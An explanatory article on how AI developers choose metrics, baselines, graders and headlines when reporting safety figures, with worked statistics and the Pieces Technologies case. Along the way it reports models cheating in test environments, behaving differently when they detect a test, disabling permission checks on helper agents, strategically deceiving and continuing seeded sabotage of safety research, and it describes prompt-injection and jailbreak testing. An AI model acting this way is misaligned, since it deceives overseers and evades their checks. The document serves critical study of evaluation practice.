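# How AI developers construct and report best-case performance figures in safety claims

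## What a safety figure is and how a true one can mislead

A safety figure is a number that an AI developer publishes as evidence that one of its systems is safe or has become safer. It might be the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, or how much less often it gives some kind of bad answer than the previous version did. Developers get these numbers from evaluations, in which they give a model tasks or prompts and score its responses. An accurate figure can still mislead readers, because the company that sells the model usually decided what to count, what to compare it with, how to run the test and which result to announce.

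### Where the figures appear

Most safety figures first appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model (Google calls it a model card). Cards vary in length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, is over 200 pages long. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long, and a separate report covers the most serious risks. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a different schedule. Each one covers all of its models and the precautions around them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long.

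Few customers will read that much. They are more likely to read the launch post, where safety gets a paragraph or two alongside coding, speed and price. Statements to the press are even shorter. In its June 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour (such as deceiving users or helping them with misuse) as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model, and referred readers to the system card for the rest.

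The developer's own staff write nearly all of this and do most of the testing behind it. Anthropic states in the Fable 5.1 card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outsiders also contribute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a firm that evaluates AI models.

The readers of safety figures include businesses, academics and legislators. VentureBeat presented a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models as useful to businesses choosing between them. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores the company's openness item by item and quotes Anthropic's system card as evidence. Legislators have started asking about denominators. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs, the office of US Representative Casar wrote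 to ask what period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered.

### The parts of a figure

In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy. That means about 0.047% will, or roughly one output in 2,100. OpenAI had to make a series of decisions to produce this estimate, and every safety figure requires the same decisions.

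A safety figure depends on which failures the developer counts. OpenAI's measure here counts an output as a failure only if it contains something that company policy disallows, so a cold or useless reply passes. This choice can affect which models look safer. When OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's models for hallucinations (made-up facts stated as true), the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more things up. Claude looks better if only false answers count as failures, but it may not if unanswered questions count too. Other measures define a failure by a cut-off on a scale. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 showed awareness of being in a test in 43% of its audit transcripts. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this is the share of transcripts that scored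 6 or higher on a scale of 1 to 10. A cut-off of 5 or 7 could have given a different percentage from the same transcripts.

A safety figure also depends on which cases are tested. For the harassment estimate, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new final reply. The cases therefore resemble production traffic, meaning what real users send. The same card includes another set of tests that OpenAI built around prompts its existing models were handling badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on those are "not representative of average production traffic". In a test for gender stereotypes, OpenAI chose prompts that it considers ten times harder than normal use and divided the measured result by ten before publishing it. That correction may be fair, but the factor of ten is a judgement, and readers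 who skip the paragraph above the table will not know it was applied.

The grader is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. It is usually another AI model, and it makes mistakes in both directions. In one of the 2025 tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for its grader's errors. Google DeepMind manually reviewed the content that its automated graders had flagged for Gemini 3 Pro, and found that it was overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Such a review is worth doing, but it can only make the model look better, because the reviewer never sees the harmful answers that the grader missed. People can also be too quick to blame the grader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) at first thought a grader's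 reports of cheating were bugs, then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed its own code.

A baseline is whatever the figure is compared with, such as an earlier model, a rival, a human, or the same model without safeguards. On Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic reported both comparisons in the card, but a launch post that included only one could truthfully have announced an improvement over Mythos 5 or a regression from Opus 5.

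Test conditions matter as much, and they can make a product look either less safe or safer than it is. OpenAI's harassment estimate covers the model alone, without the filters and monitoring around it, so the deployed product should do better. Its tests of prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in an email or web page for the model to find) favor the model, because they came from the same data as its training. OpenAI says they don't show how the model would handle new attacks.

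Finally, the developer chooses which results readers will see. OpenAI announced that it would leave two tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, out of future system cards until it had repaired them. Both measure how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and the results on both had got markedly worse. OpenAI's staff read samples by hand and concluded that much of the decline probably came from mismatched graders. They may well be right, and they explained their reasoning publicly, but they inspected the samples because the results were bad.

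### Three headlines from one test

Suppose a developer puts the same 1,000 dangerous requests to an old model and a new one. (The numbers are invented.) The old model gives 40 harmful answers and the new one gives 10. Each of these headlines is true:

- "Harmful answers cut by 75%." The number fell by 30, and 30 is 75% of 40.
- "Safe answers up three percentage points." They rose from 96% to 99%.
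- "One dangerous request in 100 still gets a harmful answer." That is 10 out of 1,000.

The 75% is a relative reduction, the fall in the failure rate as a share of the old rate. The three points are an absolute reduction, the fall in percentage points. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the relative reduction is (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ and the absolute reduction is p₀ − p₁. The third headline uses only p₁, so it doesn't show the improvement.

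Relative and absolute reductions can each mislead. A relative reduction is a reasonable measure of how well a fix worked, and it has an advantage when the test is harder than ordinary use. Suppose the old model failed on 0.04% of everyday requests. If the fix works equally well there, the rate drops to 0.01%, which is still a 75% cut, but the absolute reduction shrinks from three percentage points to 0.03. Somebody has to check the assumption that the fix works equally well on everyday requests. A relative reduction reported without a starting rate also hides the size of the problem, since a drop from 40 failures in a thousand to 10 and a drop from 4 in a million to 1 are both 75% cuts.

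An absolute reduction without a starting rate is just as hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's table gives Gemini 3 Pro's results as percentage-point changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lists −10.4% for text safety, apparently a fall in policy violations. That would be about 95% of the violations if the older model broke policy on 11% of the test prompts, but about 17% if it broke policy on 60%. The table doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell which is closer to the actual reduction.

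### Best-case, false and misread figures

A best-case figure is a true safety figure that a developer obtained through choices of metric, comparison, conditions or selection that favour the developer. A figure counts as best-case whatever the motive for those choices. The people who made them may have had good technical reasons, or may never have noticed that they had a choice.

Some measurements by peralice show how large the effect can be. In a test environment with a tempting shortcut planted in it, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, against 57% for Fable 5.1. Then peralice added one line at the top of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate fell to 7%, and Fable 5.1's only to 53%. So the newer model cheats 40% less often than the older one without the line, and 87% less often with it. A company that ran only the version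 with the extra line and announced the 87% would be publishing a best-case figure, and every word of the announcement would be true. (Anthropic did no such thing. These are an outsider's numbers from one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.)

A false figure misreports the test and can be fixed with a correction. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark and fixed charts labeled with the wrong model's name. A best-case figure can mislead even when it reports the test accurately, so the remedy is to print the less flattering numbers next to it.

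Sometimes readers misinterpret a figure that the developer reported properly. For example, someone might quote GPT-5.4's error rates on deliberately difficult prompts as the rate at which ChatGPT misbehaves, even though OpenAI published a warning against this with the results.

Some cases are borderline. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, in internal use, worked around restrictions or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is a single output, and a long task can take hundreds. If a task took 200 and the incidents were independent, a rate of 0.01% would mean that about one task in 50 included an incident. That estimate is too high for tasks of that length, because the true rate is below 0.01% and incidents probably cluster. Still, counting by completion gives the smallest percentage. Anthropic names the unit, which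 counts in its favour, but does not convert the figure to a rate per task. A reasonable test for such cases is whether another sensible choice would have produced a much weaker figure, and whether the developer reported it.

### Why developers hold things back

Some test material is too dangerous to publish. One of Anthropic's biology evaluations checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into disease-causing viruses and evade the screening that gene-synthesis companies use. Publishing the successful answers would amount to publishing instructions. Publication can also spoil a test, since later models may train on the questions. Confidential review partly solves these problems. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report with five passages that the public version lacks.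 But companies can withhold too much. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had one of its own Claude models review the August 2026 risk report. The review criticized Anthropic for blacking out an entire incident when it could have printed an abstracted account, and Anthropic called the criticism fair.

Developers also worry, with reason, that results from hard tests can mislead. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its evaluations use situations "specifically designed to be difficult" and that it keeps making them harder. The failure rate on such a test can stay level for years while the models improve. But developers can address this by also publishing an estimate for ordinary traffic, rather than withholding both figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card includes both, each with its caveats.

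Most disclosure so far has been voluntary. Anthropic says its transparency pages describe how it is meeting voluntary commitments, although it now also has obligations under a California law and the EU's AI Act. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of the risk reports, credits the company with revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

Critics can also choose true figures that mislead. The Next Web's headline figure of 133 million contractor chats comes from Anthropic's own report. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. Anthropic then had a model search every message that people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly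 concerning misuse. The lapse was serious and the headline is accurate, but 133 million is the number of unfiltered exchanges, not harmful ones. Publishing the report also exposed Anthropic to a kind of headline its rivals have not faced, since, according to The Next Web, none of them has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

These reasons justify withholding prompts, transcripts and attack details, but not the starting failure rate, the number of cases or the grader's error rate, none of which would help anyone build a weapon. The same goes for a pass mark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asks Anthropic to say what biology score would trigger its next risk threshold.

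A reader who has only the published documents can still get a long way by working through these checks in order:

1. Restate the headline as a claim that some result could prove wrong. Superlatives need this most, such as Google's claim that Gemini 3 had been through its most comprehensive safety evaluations yet.
2. Find out what the developer counted as a failure, and how many cases stand behind the percentage.
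3. Identify the baseline. OpenAI's "65–80%" fall in unsatisfactory answers on mental health means little without it.
4. Look at the conditions of the test, including whether the attackers could adapt to the defence.
5. Search for results that the developer left out.
6. Ask whether anyone independent has repeated the test, and what they found.

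## Restating the headline as a claim that could be proved wrong

To restate a headline as a claim that a result could contradict, a reader has to name the behaviour, the cases, the rate and the baseline, and note which of these the developer did not specify.

In Google's November 2025 launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) wrote that the model shows "reduced sycophancy", meaning that it flatters users less. This claim could be proved wrong if it were restated as "on the same prompts, Gemini 3 Pro flatters the user in x% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in y%, where x is smaller than y". The claim may be true, but neither the launch post nor the model card gives x, y or the prompts, so nobody outside Google could tell if it were false.

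### Superlatives

In the same paragraph, Hassabis and colleagues state that Gemini 3 has had "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any Google AI model". Fortune (2025) repeated the sentence in its launch story, attributing it to Google.

This claim is about effort, so it would be true even of a model that failed every test, as long as Google had tested it more thoroughly than its predecessors. To contradict it, a reader would need measures of effort for at least two models: how many evaluations Google ran, what kinds of harm they covered, how hard the testers tried, how many hours outsiders spent and who those outsiders were.

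Google supplies some of this in the model card and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), its 25-page report on the most serious risks. The report doesn't give a total number of tests, but they include 12 hard hacking challenges, 13 new ones that simulate whole attacks, 11 tests of situational awareness (whether a model can work out its own circumstances and use them), and four or five tests of stealth (the count differs between pages). Google also retired its other hacking tests because they added little information. Google doesn't define "comprehensive", so it's unclear whether replacing weak tests with strong ones makes a set more comprehensive.

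The model card is also imprecise about coverage. Google DeepMind notes that its content-safety results table lists the same types of evaluation as an earlier card. Its red-teamers, who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, covered more kinds of issue than they had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how many more.

Depth is the only measure with figures for both models, and the evidence is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro got 75 attempts at each hacking challenge, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Pro benefited from "increased attempt budgets" compared with prior generations, which is true compared with the Gemini 2.0 models, which got 10 to 30 attempts, but not with 2.5 Pro. However, Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps in each attempt and had better tools, including a web search tool that the earlier models lacked.

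Google describes the outside testing less precisely. In the launch post, Hassabis and colleagues name Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors and say that the UK's AI Security Institute had early access. The longer report calls them "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader can't tell who tested what, or whether one firm or several worked on a given risk. Outside testers ran about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Google doesn't say how many hours any of the testers spent, and they tested an earlier version of the model, which Google describes as similar to the one it released.

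I think the superlative is probably true, since the 13 simulated attacks alone were a substantial addition. But anyone who wanted to dispute it would have little information beyond the 75 and the 100.

The phrase "most comprehensive" also leaves out what the testing found. According to Google DeepMind, the outside evaluators saw "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's own experts thought severe harm was very unlikely, because the model is not good enough at stealth. Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than 2.5 Pro, but was no better at changing people's minds. Thorough testing ought to turn up results like these, and Google did publish them. But someone who reads only the launch post will probably take "most comprehensive" as good news about how the model behaves.

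Some superlatives are easier to test. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that an outside partner found Fable 5's safeguards against hacking requests the most robust of any model it had tested. It also reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message requests, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. One harmful answer would have disproved the second claim. The post omits the partner's name, the number of requests and the names of most of the models the partner compared.

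Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but published its first model card about three weeks later, so until then there was nothing to check. Google explained that the release had been experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a commitment to openness that it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A later disclosure makes the delay look worse. Google DeepMind says Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think were the first models to reach its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, although it concluded that neither had reached the critical level above it. Google published Gemini 3 Pro's card and its longer safety report in the same month as the model.

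### "Up to" and other maximums

A claim worded as a maximum is almost impossible to contradict. If a vendor says that its filter blocks "up to 99%" of attacks, a test where it blocks 40% doesn't refute the claim, and only a result above 99% would. Yet many people take 99% to be the rate they will get.

The best evidence for this comes from advertisements for windows. Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim*, studied the question for the US Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices misleading advertising. Interviewers in shopping malls in five parts of the country showed 360 homeowners one of three versions of a real advertisement, chosen at random:

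- The first promised that the windows were "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills.
- The second was identical but left out the words "up to".
- The third kept "up to" and added a box stating that the average owner saves about 25%.

The interviewers took the advertisement away and asked how many users could expect to save about 47%, based on what it had said or suggested. Among people who saw the "up to" version, 48.2% said half or more would, compared with 40.9% for the version without "up to" and 46.1% for the version with the box. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study found no sign that "up to" made people more cautious.

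With about 115 people in each group, a gap had to reach roughly 13 percentage points to count as significant, so the study could have missed a small effect. The box did change some answers. Asked for their own opinion, 13.0% of those who had seen the box believed that all or almost all users would save 47%, against 26.3% of those who had seen "up to" alone. But only 30 of the 115 people who saw the box could recall what it said, and the average expected saving barely changed, from 37.1% to 36.2%. These were homeowners in malls, and a security manager reading a system card may be more careful. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a caveat under a headline will correct the impression the headline gives.

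When it released the study, the FTC said advertisers should be able to show that consumers are likely to achieve the maximum under normal circumstances. It had already required five window sellers to have evidence that "all or almost all" buyers would achieve it. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What is the FTC "Up To"?* (2012) explains that the agency presented this stricter standard as a remedy for those companies, not as a general rule.

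"Up to" claims also appear in AI advertising. In August 2025, Amazon Web Services advertised a tool for catching false statements by chatbots as delivering "up to 99% verification accuracy". To restate that as a claim that could be proved wrong, a customer would have to ask for the tool's average accuracy, the kinds of text it was measured on, and how far accuracy falls on the worst of them.

More often, a best-case or worst-case figure appears without the words "up to". Anthropic reports in the card that, in a test run by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker using prompt injection against Mythos 5 has a 0.1% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 4.8% chance within 100 attempts. A company that quoted only the first figure would be describing an attacker who tries only once.

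Maximum scores can also make a model look more dangerous. Google DeepMind counts a hacking challenge as solved if any one of the attempts succeeds, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 doesn't mean it usually succeeds. This is the right way to count for a dangerous ability, because a real attacker can also try repeatedly and keep the attempt that works. A customer buying protection, however, needs to know how well it usually works and how badly it can fail.

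### Reassuring summaries

A summary can be accurate and still direct attention away from the worst results. In 2026 researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, accused Anthropic of this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that Mythos 5 had become worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, and was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. They wrote that Anthropic had disclosed all three results, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

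The card supports them to different degrees. On self-harm, the decline is real and Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic judged 54% of Mythos 5's simulated multi-turn conversations appropriate throughout, down from 70% for Mythos Preview, its restricted predecessor. The margins of error are 13 to 14 points, so chance could explain the drop, but Anthropic's own experts also read the conversations and found Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall. In the executive summary, Anthropic first says that the models perform similarly to earlier ones, then mentions "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm. It adds that changes to the instructions it gives the model in its own chat app largely dealt with the problem. With those instructions, Fable 5 scored 96%, against 85% for Opus 4.8. A business that builds a product on Fable 5 without similar instructions gets something closer to the 58% that Fable 5 scored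 on its own.

The criticism is stronger on prompt injection. Anthropic introduces its results by calling the Mythos models "our most resilient models against prompt injection to date" and Fable 5 its most robust generally available model. Restated, the second claim is that attacks succeed less often against Fable 5 than against any other generally available Anthropic model, in every setting Anthropic tested. Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. The table gives attack success rates with extended reasoning switched on. The last three rows include the safeguards in use at the time.

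| Setting | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% |
| Browsing the web | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The restated claim fails in the last row, where attacks on the web browser succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8, which was generally available. The claim about "the Mythos models" is better supported, partly because it also covers Mythos Preview, which did better than Mythos 5 on everything except the benchmark. The benchmark result is the only prompt-injection result that Anthropic singles out in the executive summary, although it writes later in the card that its models have scored near the maximum there for several releases. Anthropic also developed new browser safeguards, under which none of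 the attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, and said that it planned to deploy them. Simula's criticism therefore applies to the safeguards in use when the card came out, but it may soon have become outdated.

The "seven times" figure needs restating too. It comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose results Anthropic reproduces in the card. The institute's testers gave each model a record of work in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging AI safety research, and let it continue. Mythos 5 actively carried on with the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. When the testers did not start the sabotage for it, Mythos 5 never sabotaged anything. Simula's published summary omits the rates and the fact that the testers had started the sabotage, so readers could easily think the model sabotages research unprompted.

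Anthropic's wording has the opposite problem. In its list of key findings, on page 100, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable" to such attacks than other recent Claude models. "Somewhat" is a mild word for 14% against 1% or 2%, and the executive summary doesn't mention the result. The institute called the increase noteworthy but said it was unsure what the increase meant for real use.

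In the launch post, Anthropic says that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, which matches the card's main audit. The card also ranks Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview, but Anthropic leaves this out of the post, where it invites Mythos Preview users to upgrade.

Simula also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credits Anthropic with telling readers more than OpenAI or Google does about how its models compare with competitors'. Anthropic has since put some bad news nearer the front of its documentation. In the opening pages of the card for Fable 5.1, it refers to its "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

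### Conclusions with no failing score

Some headlines give a verdict on a whole area of risk, such as that a model lacks dangerous biological abilities. To restate one of these as a claim that could be proved wrong, a reader needs to know what score would have led the developer to the opposite verdict. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers rarely state this score. He reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that they usually gave results and a conclusion without explaining how one led to the other.

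In one of his examples, OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI still concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In another, Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with no human scores for comparison. In a third, which involved a set of three simulated networks, Anthropic wrote only that Claude Opus 4 had done generally better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

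Stein-Perlman also argued that the scores were too low because the companies hadn't tried hard enough to draw out what their models could do. When other researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with a better setup, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the model got several attempts. If a weak setup can lower scores that much, a low score is poor evidence that a model is safe.

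One reader of the post replied that a very high bar is reasonable because short tests leave out the long memory and continual learning that real work requires. That may be right, but the companies could have made that argument in their reports and stated how high the bar was. Stein-Perlman conceded that Google's hacking results were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was correct.

Later reports partly answer him. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's help on weapons with what a person could find on the web, and gave the model more tools than its predecessors had. The model passed the early-warning threshold for hacking by solving 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the 2.5 models. The report also makes clear that Google ruled out the critical level because the model solved none of the 13 simulated attacks from start to finish. Readers still don't know whether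 solving one or five of the 13 would have changed that conclusion, and Google calls these results preliminary.

Google changed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons between Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, when it revised its framework to, it says, track real-world harm more closely. Deep Think had reached the old early-warning threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a benchmark of laboratory biology and about the same on one of virology, but Google DeepMind reports that it has not reached the new threshold. The revision may well be an improvement, but without a number for either threshold, outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the revision.

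Anthropic's June 2026 card has the same gap, even where the company defines its threshold. Anthropic says that a model reaches its upper tier of risk for manipulation if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5 with less training to refuse harmful requests on two simulated campaigns. The model met 67.1% of the success criteria in a campaign to discourage people from voting and 46.8% in one to inflame social divisions. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the upper tier because it would still need substantial human direction. But Anthropic doesn't say how to convert the share of criteria met into a share of human oversight. To make a claim that could be proved wrong, Anthropic would have to state the completion rate at which it would have reached the opposite conclusion.

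## Checking what was counted and how many cases stand behind it

A failure rate is a fraction, and the developer decides which outputs count as failures, who judges them, what to divide by (replies, conversations or patients) and how many cases to check. These decisions matter more when the rate is smaller, because a few extra failures can double it.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton investigated the company under the state's law against deceptive trade practices while at least four large Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. The two sides settled in September 2024, as the Texas Attorney General (2024) announced in a press release.

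Paxton's office alleged that Pieces' accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about how accurate and safe the product was. The office did not announce a corrected rate or respond when Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, asked how it had investigated. Pieces says it gave the state an interview and extensive documents, including its calculations.

The company denied any wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It accused the attorney general of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said doesn't mention the safety of its products. It also pointed out that the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in such summaries by risk.

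Pieces paid no penalty. Under the settlement, it must clearly state what any metric it advertises means and how it calculated the result. It must also give customers documentation on the kinds of data and models behind its products, their intended uses, and their known or reasonably knowable risks to patients. It has to tell its directors and employees about the order and submit to compliance monitoring. The order lasts five years, but Pieces can ask the state to end it after one year.

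### What Pieces counted

The reported rate depends heavily on how a company defines "severe". Abridge, another company that sells AI for clinical notes, calls an unsupported statement "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would most likely have a negative effect on care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. It puts less dangerous errors in lower classes. Two companies could therefore examine the same summaries and publish very different rates, depending on how each classifies an error such as a slightly wrong dose. Readers also tend to drop the word "severe". The HIPAA Journal reported that Pieces had claimed "an error rate of less than 1 per 100,000", which would cover every error, however trivial.

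Pieces had a point about the lack of a common standard. Researchers have since proposed some. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes a system for classifying errors in medical summaries. But a company can publish its own definition without waiting for the industry to agree on one.

A year before the settlement, in a press release about its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) reported a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, a ceiling a hundred times higher than the later one. A bullet point at the top of the same release gave a hallucination rate of "<.001", without a percent sign or the word "severe". As a proportion, .001 is 0.1%, so the two figures match, but a reader who took it for a percentage would get 1 in 100,000. The chief executive said at the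 time that the rate was improving rapidly. It may have improved a hundredfold, but the company would need to show that it had kept the same definition and method throughout.

Counting errors per summary rather than per patient also made the rate look smaller. Pieces wrote those million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. If 0.1% of summaries contained a severe error and the errors were independent, about 1.4% of patients would have had at least one. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would lower that share. In the same release, Pieces compared its rate with studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. A record can hold many notes, so it is more likely to contain an error than a single summary is.

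A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks summaries at random, a second AI compares them with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews and corrects the flagged ones. In this process, the physician can dismiss false alarms but never sees errors that the second AI missed. If that AI catches only half of the severe errors, the true rate is double the measured one. Google's manual review of flagged content for Gemini 3 Pro had the same weakness.

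### How many clean cases a small rate needs

Suppose each summary has a probability p of containing a severe error, and that errors are independent. The probability of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see how high p could be while a clean result remained plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

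p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. If a tester finds no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Cases checked, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

To support its claim at this standard, Pieces would need to have checked about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If it found one, it would need to have checked about 474,000, and if it found two, about 630,000. A physician who spent two minutes on each summary and worked 2,000 hours a year would take five years to read 300,000.

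Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But neither the company's statements to the press nor the attorney general's announcement gives the number of summaries checked.

Checking 300,000 summaries is feasible if an AI screens them, provided the company also measures how often the screener misses a severe error. The company could plant 100 known errors and count how many the screener catches. If the screener caught all 100, the rule of three would put its miss rate at no more than about 3%, which would hardly change the result. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though, so physicians should also read some of the summaries the screener passed.

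The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the claim is about. Summaries of the same patient often aren't independent, since software that gets an allergy wrong in Monday's summary may copy the mistake into Tuesday's. If each patient had 14 summaries, 300,000 summaries would cover only about 22,000 patients and would be weaker evidence than summaries of 300,000 different people.

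The rule is also useful when a developer reports a perfect score. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had complied with none of the harmful single-message requests an outside partner sent, but didn't say how many there were. If the partner sent 100, the true compliance rate for such requests could still be as high as 3%. With 3,000 requests, that upper bound would fall to 0.1%.

For rates that aren't close to 0% or 100%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a report omits the sample size, a reader can sometimes estimate it by solving this formula for n. In Anthropic's tests of simulated conversations about self-harm, Mythos 5 scored 54% and Mythos Preview 70%, with margins of 13 to 14 points. About 50 conversations per model would produce margins of that size, and halving them would take about 200 conversations per model.

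Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, use the example of a developer claiming that its model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts on a public benchmark. They argue that checking this claim requires the prompts, the exact model version, the instructions for judging and the scoring rules, but that developers typically withhold the prompts and omit the instructions to raters. Releasing the prompts would also reveal the sample size. With 100 prompts, the 94% figure has a margin of error of nearly five percentage points, so a rival model that scored 90% might be no worse. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 1.5 points.

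### An estimate for ordinary traffic

OpenAI used far more cases to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs will not violate its harassment policy. The remaining 0.0466% equals 466 violations per million outputs. Counting violations per million makes changes easier to see. If the violation rate doubled, the percentage would fall only from 99.9534% to 99.9068%, while the count would rise from 466 to 932.

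OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) later described the method in detail and checked how well it had worked in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model and have a grader, another OpenAI model with fixed instructions, judge whether the new model's replies break a given policy. The forecast is the share of replies the grader flags. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

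The sample covers ordinary use of ChatGPT by people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that calls the model directly, OpenAI staff, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecast may not hold for those.

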